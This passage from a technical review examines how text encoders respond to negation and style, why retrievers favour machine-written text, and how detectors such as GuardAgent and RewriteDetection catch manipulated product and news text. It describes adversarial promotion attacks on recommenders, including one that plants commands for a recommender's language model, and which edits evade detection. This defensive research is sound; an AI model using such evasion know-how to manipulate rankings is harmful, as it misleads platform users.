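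where $s(u, n)$ is the score of headline $n$ for reader $u$, and $n_k$ is the edited headline. Dividing by $\tau$, the typical spread of scores among the articles offered to a reader, makes different recommenders comparable. Chen and colleagues use a scale of this kind in training their defence. The absolute value prevents increases for some readers from cancelling decreases for others. The researchers would also report the average without it, which shows whether an edit promotes the article.

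The ratio $D_{\text{semantic}} / D_{\text{stylistic}}$ measures an encoder's sensitivity to meaning relative to style. Suppose semantic edits change the self-attention recommender's scores by 0.40 on average and stylistic edits change them by 0.20. The ratio is then 2, so this recommender is more sensitive to meaning than to style, but self-attention may not be the reason. A ratio of 1.5 for the convolutional recommender would support the conjecture, while a ratio of 2.5 would mean that self-attention has made the encoder relatively less sensitive to meaning.

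The number of headlines matters more than the number of readers. An edit changes the article's vector, and every reader's score depends on that same change. A test with 50,000 readers and 20 headlines would therefore provide little more than 20 independent observations. With 300 headlines, the margin of error would be about a quarter as large as with 20.

Even in well-matched pairs, the semantic edit may change the encoder's input more than the stylistic edit does, because the word vectors for "heart" and "liver" are probably further apart than those for "heart" and "cardiac". This can raise the ratio for both recommenders, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that self-attention is responsible. A second set of pairs, matched by the distance between the old and new word vectors, would show how much of the sensitivity comes from the vectors. Edits that add a word, such as "not", need their own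 stylistic counterparts, perhaps adding a word like "indeed" in the same position.

Researchers could start with the GPT-4o rewrites that Zhao and colleagues released. Readers could label a sample, and the two recommenders could score it. Many of the rewrites change most of the headline, though, so the researchers would first have to find semantic and stylistic rewrites that differ from their originals by similar amounts.

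## How text embeddings respond to negation, paraphrase and machine-written prose

An encoder can give nearly the same vector to two texts that make opposite claims, or very different vectors to two texts that make the same claim. Promotion attacks are a poor way to study either error because attackers keep whatever raises the score and often change claim and tone together. Researchers have controlled the edits more carefully when testing search engines and sentence encoders, which turn a sentence or passage into one vector. Like the text encoders in recommenders, many of these systems are related to BERT, but they haven't been trained on clicks.

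### Small edits that reverse a claim

Developers usually compare texts by cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that seven of the eight kinds of task in MTEB, a standard benchmark for text encoders, rely on similarity between vectors, and that this similarity mainly reflects topic. A sentence and its negation have the same topic, so they usually get similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". In a test reported in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negation of a reference answer was the second most similar sentence to that answer.

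Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The software raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. One original instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the rewrite said to administer the drug instead. The similarity was 0.9608, so the software raised no alarm.

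The software missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. It also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, with similarities from 0.869 to 0.993, so at least one scored lower than the reversed instruction about the drug. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on changed and faithful texts) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

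The next table compares four kinds of change. AUC here is the chance that an edit that changes the meaning gets a lower similarity than a faithful rewrite. An AUC of 0 means that every edit that changed the meaning got a higher similarity than every faithful rewrite.

| Change | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
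| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The encoder did much worse on degrees of obligation and on quantities than on negation. Those changes are similar to the ones in LANCE's coffee headline, where "moderate" disappeared and "may" became "can". The figures describe only one encoder, and they are imprecise because the two sets contain only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites.

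### Separating meaning from word overlap

An encoder that ignored meaning should have an AUC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. Frias attributes the lower score to how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, while restating it in fresh language replaces most of the words. He measures overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. In his examples, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. An encoder that responds mainly to wording will therefore rate the restatement as the bigger change.

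Restating a sentence moved its vector farther than reversing its meaning in all 180 comparisons, which covered 20 sentences and nine encoder configurations. The restatements moved the vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. Frias briefly treated this as a main finding, then withdrew it because the comparison had not separated the effect of meaning from the effect of the number of words changed.

His main experiment separates changes of meaning from changes of wording. Each of 20 original sentences has four variants, which either keep or change the meaning and share either many or few words with the original. At equal word overlap, changes of meaning moved the vector further than faithful rewrites in 29 of 36 comparisons. The AUC for detecting a change of meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the encoder and the task. For total reversals against close paraphrases, the two best encoders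 reached 0.79 to 0.90. The encoder in the audited software stayed near 0.5, which is chance level.

This experiment comes close to the matched test proposed in the previous section, and most comparisons fit Zhao and colleagues' conjecture about self-attention. But the encoder families that Frias names all use self-attention, so the experiment can't show that self-attention is responsible. The wide differences between the families suggest that training or other design choices matter a lot. The experiment is also small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap, and only one person judged the pairs.

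The encoders were far better at detecting changes of wording than changes of meaning. All nine configurations separated variants with high overlap from those with low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.975. The gap in overlap was deliberately large, and a narrower gap lowered the AUC to between 0.62 and 0.93. An encoder can therefore respond to meaning when overlap is fixed but still respond mostly to wording in ordinary use, where overlap varies.

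A high cosine similarity doesn't mean that an encoder has missed a negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that match text to images and subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The difference was 31 per cent as long as the vectors themselves, and it pointed in broadly the same direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is

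$$\|r' - r\| = \sqrt{2(1 - c)}$$

A distance of 0.31 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.95. The two instructions about the study drug are 0.28 apart by the same formula. In a recommender, such a shift can change an article's rank a lot if the user vector has a large component in the direction of the shift, but has no effect if the user vector is at right angles to it.

Swapped roles are a harder test because the words don't change at all. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) compares "a blue dog and a red car" with "a blue car and a red dog", which describes a different scene. An encoder has to distinguish these captions while matching the first to "a red car and a blue dog", which describes the same scene. NRMS can't do this because it ignores word order. BERT takes word order into account, but its final vector may still not preserve which colour belongs to which object.

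### Sensitivity to style in search

Encoders can react strongly to edits that leave the claim intact. The full restatements above are one example, and so are typos, which raised products' exposure on RecFormer in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In search, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) cites earlier studies that found preferences related to passage length, the position of matching terms and formal writing.

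The most extensive evidence concerns passages rewritten by language models. Most of these studies use neural retrievers, which are search systems that encode a query and a passage separately and compare their vectors. A news recommender works in much the same way, with the reader in place of the query.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, used Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (Wikipedia passages that answer questions). They put the originals and rewrites in one collection and ran the usual queries. The table shows how often the top result was the human-written or machine-written version of a relevant passage.

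| Search system | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

BM25, which matches keywords without a neural network, tended to rank the human versions higher, while the other three, all neural retrievers, tended to rank the machine versions higher. Many search engines use a second model to reorder the first results, which can increase the advantage of machine versions. When one such model, monoT5, reordered BM25's results on SciFact, a machine version came first for 39.7 per cent of queries and a human version for 19.7 per cent.

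Dai and colleagues didn't give Llama 2 the queries, so it couldn't tailor its rewrites to them. They also checked that the rewrites were comparable to the human-written originals. Each retriever was about equally accurate when it searched only human or only machine text. People also compared 50 pairs each from SciFact and NQ320K without knowing which version was which. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact pairs and 49 of the NQ320K pairs.

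These checks support the view that the versions were equally relevant, but they don't establish that the versions made the same claims. A rewritten abstract with a wrong percentage can be just as relevant to a query as the original. Another limitation is that the judges were the researchers and their colleagues. As further evidence, Dai and colleagues report that most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the reversed drug instruction also reached that level, although with a different encoder.

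Length might also explain the preference, since the rewritten passages in NQ320K were about 13 per cent shorter on average. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) lengthened machine-written passages from a related benchmark while trying to keep their meaning. This changed the size of the preference but not its direction in retrievers trained on relevance labels.

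### Low perplexity as an explanation

Language models tend to choose probable words, so their prose has lower perplexity than human prose. Dai and colleagues suggested that retrievers built on BERT and similar models match such text more easily. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, which raises perplexity. As average perplexity rose, average relevance scores from the retriever ANCE fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. People who checked the passages found few differences in quality between temperatures, but unusual word choices can also change what a passage says.

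They also estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression, which uses the source of a passage (human or machine) to isolate differences in perplexity. With only two sources, this amounts to dividing the gap in average score by the gap in average perplexity:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{s}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{p}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{p}_{\text{human}}}$$

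If machine versions score 0.5 higher and have a perplexity 1 point lower, the estimated effect of perplexity on score is −0.5 per point. This estimate is valid only if rewriting affects the score solely through perplexity, but rewriting also changes vocabulary and often length, and either could affect the score directly. The estimates were negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

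*Perplexity Trap* also offers a mathematical reason for the effect. BERT first learns to predict hidden words, and developers then train it to match queries with passages. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ be the loss for predicting words and $\mathcal{L}_2$ the loss for matching, which falls as the relevance score rises. Under certain conditions, the gradients with respect to the passage's token vectors $d$ satisfy

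$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial d}$$

where every entry of $K$ is positive and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Moving a token's vector slightly in a direction that lowers perplexity then also raises the relevance score.

The proof assumes that a query and its relevant passage have average vectors pointing in exactly the same direction, and that training for search preserves the link between BERT's vectors and its word predictions. It also replaces softmax with a linear function. The proof gives a possible mechanism, but real retrievers meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

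Xion and Nejdl dispute that low perplexity explains the preference. They reattached BERT's word predictor to trained retrievers to calculate perplexity from each retriever's own vectors. If the explanation is right, the version with lower perplexity should usually get the higher relevance score. It did so in only about half of pairs, and in 42.2 per cent on SciFact for Contriever trained without relevance labels. This counts against the explanation, but the word predictor may no longer fit an encoder whose parameters have changed, and the resulting errors could also push that share towards 50 per cent.

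### Training as an explanation

Xion and Nejdl's main experiment compares the same retrievers after different kinds of training. The table shows the difference between Contriever's ranking scores for human and machine versions, as a percentage of their average. Positive values mean the human versions scored higher. MS MARCO is a large public set of search queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant.

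| Training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human text from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine versions of that text | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever's architecture was the same in every row, so the architecture alone can't explain the preference. Xion and Nejdl say that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but in three of their eight cases (four retrievers on two collections) the preference moved towards human text. Some of their retrievers also became poor at search. After training on MS MARCO, their version of the E5 retriever put a relevant passage first for only 23 per cent of SciFact queries, compared with 59 per cent for the published version.

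Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from tests of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers that had learned mainly from relevance labels were biased towards machine text on all 14 datasets, while results for the others were mixed. When the researchers trained three of the others on MS MARCO and tested them again, the bias moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons.

They attribute this to differences in the training data. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. The training formula rewards anything that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so a retriever can learn to use these surface features. News recommenders train with the same type of formula, so they could likewise learn the style of clicked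 headlines.

Perplexity alone explains at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the score was between −0.033 and −0.021. Even a small effect can decide which of two nearly equivalent passages ranks higher, but other features of machine prose probably also contribute. The evidence that training is a cause is therefore stronger than the evidence that perplexity is the main mechanism.

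### Attempts to remove the preference

Dai and colleagues propose a penalty during training for cases in which a retriever favours the machine version. *Perplexity Trap* leaves the retriever unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \hat{\beta}\, p$$

Here $p$ is the passage's perplexity and $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimated effect from the regression, which is usually negative. A predictable passage therefore loses its estimated advantage. The researchers estimated $\hat{\beta}$ from only 128 training examples in one web search dataset, DL19, then applied it to other datasets.

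The correction worked well in some cases and overshot in others. For TAS-B on DL19, it reduced the preference for machine text from −49.2 to −10.0 on the same percentage scale. For ANCE on DL19, it changed the score from −21.0 to +35.0, a larger preference in the opposite direction. On SCIDOCS, four of the six retrievers ended up further from equal treatment than they started. Search accuracy usually fell by less than two points, although BERT's fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection.

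Retrievers usually learn by comparing a relevant passage with irrelevant ones, including some that look relevant. Huang and colleagues instead used only passages relevant to other queries as the irrelevant examples, so the relevant and irrelevant passages had similar surface features. The average preference between human and machine text was −0.023, compared with −0.097 for standard training, on a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to +1 (only human text). But removing the difficult examples also lowered search accuracy.

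Their second method removes one direction from each passage's vector. They averaged the difference between machine and human vectors over 1,100 pairs and scaled the result to a length of 1. If $n$ is this direction and $v$ is a passage's vector, the corrected vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\, n$$

On five datasets, this left 10 per cent of ANCE's average preference and 48 to 67 per cent of the other four retrievers' preferences. The direction may not be purely stylistic, since any systematic change of content that the language model introduced would also contribute to it. Removing it could therefore discard some useful information.

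### Machine-written text in recommenders

All the results on machine-written text so far concern search. In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied recommenders on three datasets and also found a preference for AI-generated text. They argue that a feedback loop can amplify this preference. AI text first appears among the candidate items, then enters users' histories as they choose those items, and finally becomes training data for the next version of the recommender. They tested a correction that treats the recommender as a black box and report that it can interrupt the loop.

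*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) studies reviews polished by AI. Reviews, unlike the headlines and product listings in promotion attacks, are written by customers.

In the attack studies, plain rewrites of product listings by language models slightly increased the products' exposure on RecFormer, but plain rewrites of headlines didn't reliably move news articles up. The preference found in search therefore doesn't necessarily extend to recommendation.

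The recommenders' preferences may come from their training data, which would explain such differences. The news recommenders were trained on clicks from 2019, when people wrote nearly all headlines, so there is no obvious reason for them to favour the style of later language models. The editors' headlines may also have suited readers better than the rewrites did. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

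### Similarity scores as tests of meaning

Attack studies often use cosine similarity or BERTScore to argue that an edit preserved a text's meaning, but a high score isn't enough to show this. The reversed drug instruction would pass the cosine threshold of 0.9 that PUDA uses for beauty products, if PUDA's encoder gave the pair a similar score. A cosine of 0.96 from one encoder isn't equivalent to 0.96 from another, so researchers would have to test each threshold against human judgments of meaning.

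PUDA also requires the old and new titles to share at least 70 per cent of their distinct words. The edits to the coffee headline in the first section show the effect of this condition.

| Edit | Word overlap | Kind | Passes at 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benefit" becomes "Help" | 82% | Stylistic | Yes |
| "Heart" becomes "Liver" | 82% | Semantic | Yes |
| "Not" added | 91% | Semantic | Yes |
| Informal rewrite | 28% | Stylistic | No |

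Like the cap on changed words in the first section, the condition allows edits that change the finding but rules out a rewrite that keeps it.

BERTScore has a similar weakness because it averages over tokens. If nine of ten words in a headline match with a similarity of 0.98 and the tenth, which names the wrong organ, matches with 0.80, the BERTScore is about 0.96. A faithful paraphrase whose words all match with 0.75 scores only 0.75. Anschütz and colleagues (2023), cited by Frias, found that evaluation metrics learned from language models were insensitive to negation. Neither a high nor a low BERTScore is therefore proof of whether a claim has changed.

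The problem is worst when the model used to label edits resembles the recommender being tested. Suppose that a researcher calls every edit with a cosine of at least 0.9 stylistic and every other edit semantic, then tests whether the recommender responds more to semantic edits. If both models use the same encoder and all vectors have length 1, the score $u \cdot r$ can't change by more than the distance between the old and new text vectors. A "stylistic" edit can therefore change the score by at most 0.45, while an edit with a cosine of 0.5 can change it by up to 1.

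The recommender would then seem more sensitive to meaning even if the labels had nothing to do with meaning, largely because of how the researcher sorted the edits. Using a different encoder as the judge weakens this effect but may not remove it. All nine configurations in Frias's study responded strongly to word overlap, so two different encoders can make the same mistake about the same edit.

More elaborate automatic judges haven't solved the problem either. Frias adjusted the decision for word overlap, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the data used to develop the method but 0.533 on separately written examples. He also tested a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its AUC was 0.831 on the first set of edits and 0.533 on the second. A judge that works on one researcher's examples may therefore fail on another's, so attack studies still need people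 to check a sample of the edited texts for changed claims.

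## Detecting manipulated item text

A platform with millions of listings can't have people check each one for changed claims, so it needs software that picks out suspicious text. Two rates describe how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of manipulated texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest texts it flags. A stricter detector usually has higher recall but also a higher false positive rate.

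The simplest detector calculates a text's perplexity under a language model and flags anything above a threshold, on the assumption that typos and badly chosen substitutes raise perplexity. This works for some attacks, but others barely change perplexity or even lower it.

### Why one perplexity threshold fails

The table shows the average perplexity of product titles before and after Zhang and colleagues attacked RecFormer.

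| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,159 | 612 | 4,060 |
| Chatbot rewrite | 1,771 | 502 | 1,967 |
| Added praise | 4,377 | 1,190 | 7,874 |
| DeepWordBug | 5,595 | 2,262 | 8,581 |
| PuncAttack | 2,411 | 1,018 | 3,748 |
| TextFooler | 2,071 | 961 | 3,702 |
| BERT-Attack | 7,760 | 1,764 | 10,363 |

On sports products, BERT-Attack more than tripled the average perplexity, but TextFooler lowered it by 4 per cent. A single perplexity threshold can't easily work across categories, because the average beauty title after BERT-Attack has a lower perplexity than the average original sports title. Separate thresholds for each category would solve this, but not the problem with TextFooler, which raised average perplexity on beauty products and lowered it in the other two categories. These averages don't show how much the original and manipulated titles overlap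 in perplexity, because a few very odd titles can raise an average a lot.

Attacks on news show the same split. Zhao and colleagues report that the original titles and abstracts that NAML takes as input had an average perplexity of 144. LANCE lowered this to 80, while ATR-2FT raised it to 180. Flagging text above a high perplexity threshold might catch some of ATR-2FT's rewrites but would miss most of LANCE's.

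A platform could also flag unusually predictable (low-perplexity) text. But plain rewrites by Llama 3.1, which moved articles down more often than up, had an average perplexity of 75. A low threshold that flagged LANCE's rewrites would therefore also flag many harmless ones.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tested how well a detection threshold chosen for one attack on a search engine works against another. The threshold that worked best against PRADA, which replaces words with synonyms, flagged 70 per cent of the manipulated documents and 18 per cent of the originals. Against IDEM, in which a language model writes a fluent sentence linking the document to the query, the same threshold flagged 17 per cent of the manipulated documents and 16 per cent of the originals, which is hardly better than guessing.

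Detection results are even worse for recommenders. Yang and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it flagged less than 1 per cent of honest texts, then tested it on six of Zhang and colleagues' attacks. It caught 2 per cent of the manipulated texts for Amazon musical instruments and 1 per cent for Yelp businesses, so it flagged manipulated texts about as rarely as honest ones. This is partly because the threshold was strict, but a looser one would flag more honest texts.

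### Word frequency and embedding density

Researchers studying attacks on text classifiers had already looked for better signals than perplexity. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed that attackers tend to replace words with rarer ones. In film reviews altered by one synonym attack, the typical substitute was about 12 times as rare as the original word.

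To undo a possible attack, the detector replaces each rare word in a text with the most common word of similar meaning, then runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer drops by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text. In one example, an attack changed "smart" and "sweet" in a film review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", which flipped the classifier's answer from positive to negative. The detector restored both words, and the answer flipped back. Against four attacks on long film reviews, its recall was between 76 and 92 per cent, with a false positive rate of 9 per cent.

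The method might produce more false alarms on product titles, which are full of brands and model names. These are rare words with no common synonym, and replacing one could change a recommender's score for a product even if its title had not been manipulated.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, look at the text's vector instead of its words. They take the vectors that a classifier gives to its training texts, reduce each one to 100 numbers, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, leaving out extreme cases. If class $k$ has centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, the density at a new text's vector $z$ is proportional to

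$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z - \mu_k)\right)$$

A low density means the text is unlike anything in the class, so the detector flags it. The table compares the recall of three detectors against TextFooler's attacks on BERT, with each detector set to flag 10 per cent of unmanipulated texts.

| Texts | Median length | Perplexity | Word frequency | Embedding density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
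| Long film reviews | 161 words | 49% | 85% | 97% |
| News | 44 words | 76% | 82% | 96% |
| Film review sentences | 16 words | 32% | 61% | 66% |

All three did worst on the shortest texts, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the texts' length may be the reason. Most headlines and product titles are about as short as these sentences.

Embedding density may also be better at detecting attacks on classifiers than attacks on recommenders. An attack on a classifier often stops as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the text's vector near the border between two classes, where unaltered texts are scarce. An attack on a recommender that imitates popular products could instead move the vector into a high-density region. Yoo and colleagues didn't test recommenders, so this remains a conjecture.

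### LANCE's detector

Perplexity reduces a whole text to one number, so it loses information about individual tokens. A text of four tokens that each have a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100, and so does a text with three tokens at 1/10 and one at 1/100,000. The sudden drop in probability in the second text is typical of a typo, but the perplexity doesn't show it.

Zhao and colleagues' detector uses GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each token given the ones before it. It keeps these values separate, in a list cut or padded to a fixed length. A small three-layer network learns from labelled examples to classify each list as coming from an original article or a rewrite. The researchers trained one network for LANCE and another for ATR-2FT, using 70 per cent of the texts for training and 30 per cent for testing.

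The network correctly classified more than 70 per cent of originals and LANCE rewrites of the text that NAML reads. Accuracy was lower for NRMS and LSTUR, where the attack rewrites only the titles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that titles provide too few probabilities to work with. LANCE rewrites were harder to detect than ATR-2FT rewrites on all three systems, which fits LANCE's more natural prose.

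With equal numbers of originals and rewrites, guessing would be right half the time, so 70 per cent accuracy is a modest improvement. A detector at this level might catch 70 per cent of the rewrites and also flag 30 per cent of the originals. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy, so how often their detector misses rewrites or flags originals is unknown.

The test also does not show whether the network learned to recognise the changes that promote an article or just Llama's prose, since every rewrite came from a version of Llama and the originals were news articles from 2019. Testing it on Llama rewrites not designed to promote an article would help to separate these explanations. If it flagged them as often as LANCE's rewrites, it would be detecting machine-written text.

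### RewriteDetection

Wang and colleagues designed RewriteDetection to detect texts produced by their own attack, TextSimu. It looks for signs that a machine wrote the text and that the text is promotional. It splits an item's text in two and gives the first part to a language model, which writes several continuations. The detector then compares these continuations with the real second part in two ways.

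The first comparison relies on the tendency of language models to continue a text in similar ways each time. If a language model wrote the original, the continuations should resemble it. Let $y$ be the real second part, $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ the continuations, and $G_n$ the set of all sequences of $n$ words in a text. The score for machine authorship is

$$S_A = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{n=n_0}^{N} \frac{|G_n(\hat{y}_k) \cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(y)|}$$

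If the real second part contains 20 different two-word sequences and the continuations reproduce three of them on average, sequences of this length add 0.15 to the score. The formula counts shared wording, although Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as partly semantic. A continuation that makes the same claims in different words therefore scores zero.

The second comparison concerns the ranking. The detector puts each continuation in place of the real text and counts how often the recommender suggests the item. If $c$ is this count and $C$ is the number of recommendations for all items, the score is

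$$S_R = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|c(y) - c(\hat{y}_k)|}{C}$$

An ordinary continuation should lose the advantage of text written for promotion. RewriteDetection flags an item if $S_A + \beta S_R$ exceeds 0.1, where $\beta$ is the weight on $S_R$.

The promotion score is tiny unless $\beta$ is very large. On beauty products, TextSimu placed the average target in the top-50 lists of about 392 of MoRec's 13,952 users. The lists of all 13,952 users have almost 700,000 places in total. Even if the continuations were never recommended, $S_R$ would only be about 0.0006, and $\beta$ would have to be about 180 for this score to reach the threshold on its own. The detector may therefore depend mostly on machine authorship, but Wang and colleagues don't report results for each score separately.

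The promotion score also uses an absolute difference, so an item looks suspicious even if the continuations are recommended more often than the real text. An honest seller who describes a product well could get a high score, since the language model's continuations may be less appealing.

The table compares RewriteDetection with ChatGLM2-6B, a language model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled examples of TextSimu's output. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulated.

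| Products | RewriteDetection, precision | RewriteDetection, recall | Trained ChatGLM2-6B, precision | Trained ChatGLM2-6B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.873 |
| Instruments | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.861 | 0.888 |
| Office | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.897 | 0.875 |

RewriteDetection did better on all three datasets. The same language model without training had a recall of only 0.66 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but they treat 50 per cent as guessing, which suggests equal numbers of honest and manipulated texts. If so, RewriteDetection wrongly flagged about 5 to 7 per cent of honest texts.

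RewriteDetection was tested only on TextSimu's output. It might miss an attack that changes one word of a human-written text, because the rest of the text stays the same and the continuations would probably not resemble it.

### GuardAgent

Yang and colleagues' detector, GuardAgent, gives a language model written rules about suspicious text and revises them when they lead to mistakes. The first rules come from a language model that is told what attackers want and asked to describe typical signs of manipulation, such as odd spellings and exaggerated claims.

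During training, the detector is given an honest text and a manipulated one, labels one as manipulated, and explains its choice. It is then given the right answer. After the detector makes three mistakes, a stronger model reviews them together, looking for features of the honest texts that caused false alarms, such as ordinary marketing language, and features of the manipulated texts that the detector missed. The stronger model then rewrites the rules, preferably by narrowing or refining an existing rule rather than adding a new one.

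In use, the detector judges one text at a time. It receives the final rules and the three training examples most similar to the text, with their correct labels. It answers yes or no and explains which rules apply, so a human reviewer can check its reasoning.

Yang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with six alternatives on Zhang and colleagues' six attacks.

| Detector | Amazon, recall | Amazon, false positives | Yelp, recall | Yelp, false positives |
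|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Language model with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| With random examples | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| With similar examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| With fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled examples | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

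GuardAgent had the highest recall on both datasets, though its lead on Yelp was small. It caught 68 per cent of the manipulated business names there, while just showing the language model similar examples caught 65 per cent. GuardAgent's larger advantage on Yelp was that it raised fewer false alarms.

GuardAgent's recall depends heavily on how it revises its rules. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that reviews mistakes in batches, recall fell to 0.67 on Amazon and 0.49 on Yelp, lower in both cases than with similar examples and no rules. Rules drawn from isolated mistakes may fit those cases too closely and mislead the detector about others.

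Word substitutions were the hardest edits to detect, particularly on Yelp. A detector can spot a typo or repeated exclamation marks without any information about the product, but it can't spot a plausible synonym that way. Business names vary more than product titles, so an unusual word in a business name is weaker evidence of manipulation. The difficulty of detecting substitutions is serious because they were also the most effective of these attacks on RecFormer.

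Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, an attack that was not used in training. GuardAgent detected every example with almost no false alarms. But DrunkAgent's published example contains blatant commands to the recommender's language model, surrounded by long strings of punctuation. The result shows that the rules apply beyond the original six attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would handle subtle attacks that were not used in training.

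The main test is also easier than a platform's task in two ways. First, it includes only attacks that successfully promoted their targets, whereas a real platform would also receive many failed attempts. Yoo and colleagues point out that including failed attacks makes detection harder and more realistic. Second, Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind of attack. An attacker who knows that word substitutions are harder to catch can use only those, and recall would then be lower than the average of 0.88.

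### What happens when manipulation is rare

These tests differ most from real use in the share of manipulated texts. GuardAgent's precision on Amazon was 0.97 because about half of the test texts were manipulated. On a real platform, most listings are presumably honest, so even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 listings are manipulated. With a recall of 0.88, the detector catches 88 of the 100 manipulated listings. With a false positive rate of 0.03, it also flags 297 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 88 of the 385 flagged listings are manipulated, so the precision is about 23 per cent. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of manipulated listings, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate,

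$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

The next table applies this formula to GuardAgent's results on both datasets.

| Share of listings manipulated | Precision, Amazon rates | Precision, Yelp rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 77% | 88% |
| 1% | 23% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |

The detector has a higher precision with the Yelp rates even though it misses almost a third of the attacks. When manipulation is rare, the false positive rate affects precision more than recall does. The Yelp figures are less certain because the false positive rate is rounded. A reported rate of 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so if 1 per cent of texts are manipulated, the precision could be between 31 and 58 per cent.

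If 1 per cent of listings were manipulated, RewriteDetection's precision would be about 16 per cent, slightly lower than GuardAgent's. This assumes a false positive rate of about 5 per cent, as implied by RewriteDetection's results on beauty products.

Whether 23 per cent is good enough depends on what the platform does with a flagged listing. If it removes the listing automatically, it punishes more than three honest sellers for every dishonest one. But the detector is useful for choosing listings for human review, because reviewers would read 385 listings instead of 10,000 and still find 88 of the 100 manipulated ones. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences.

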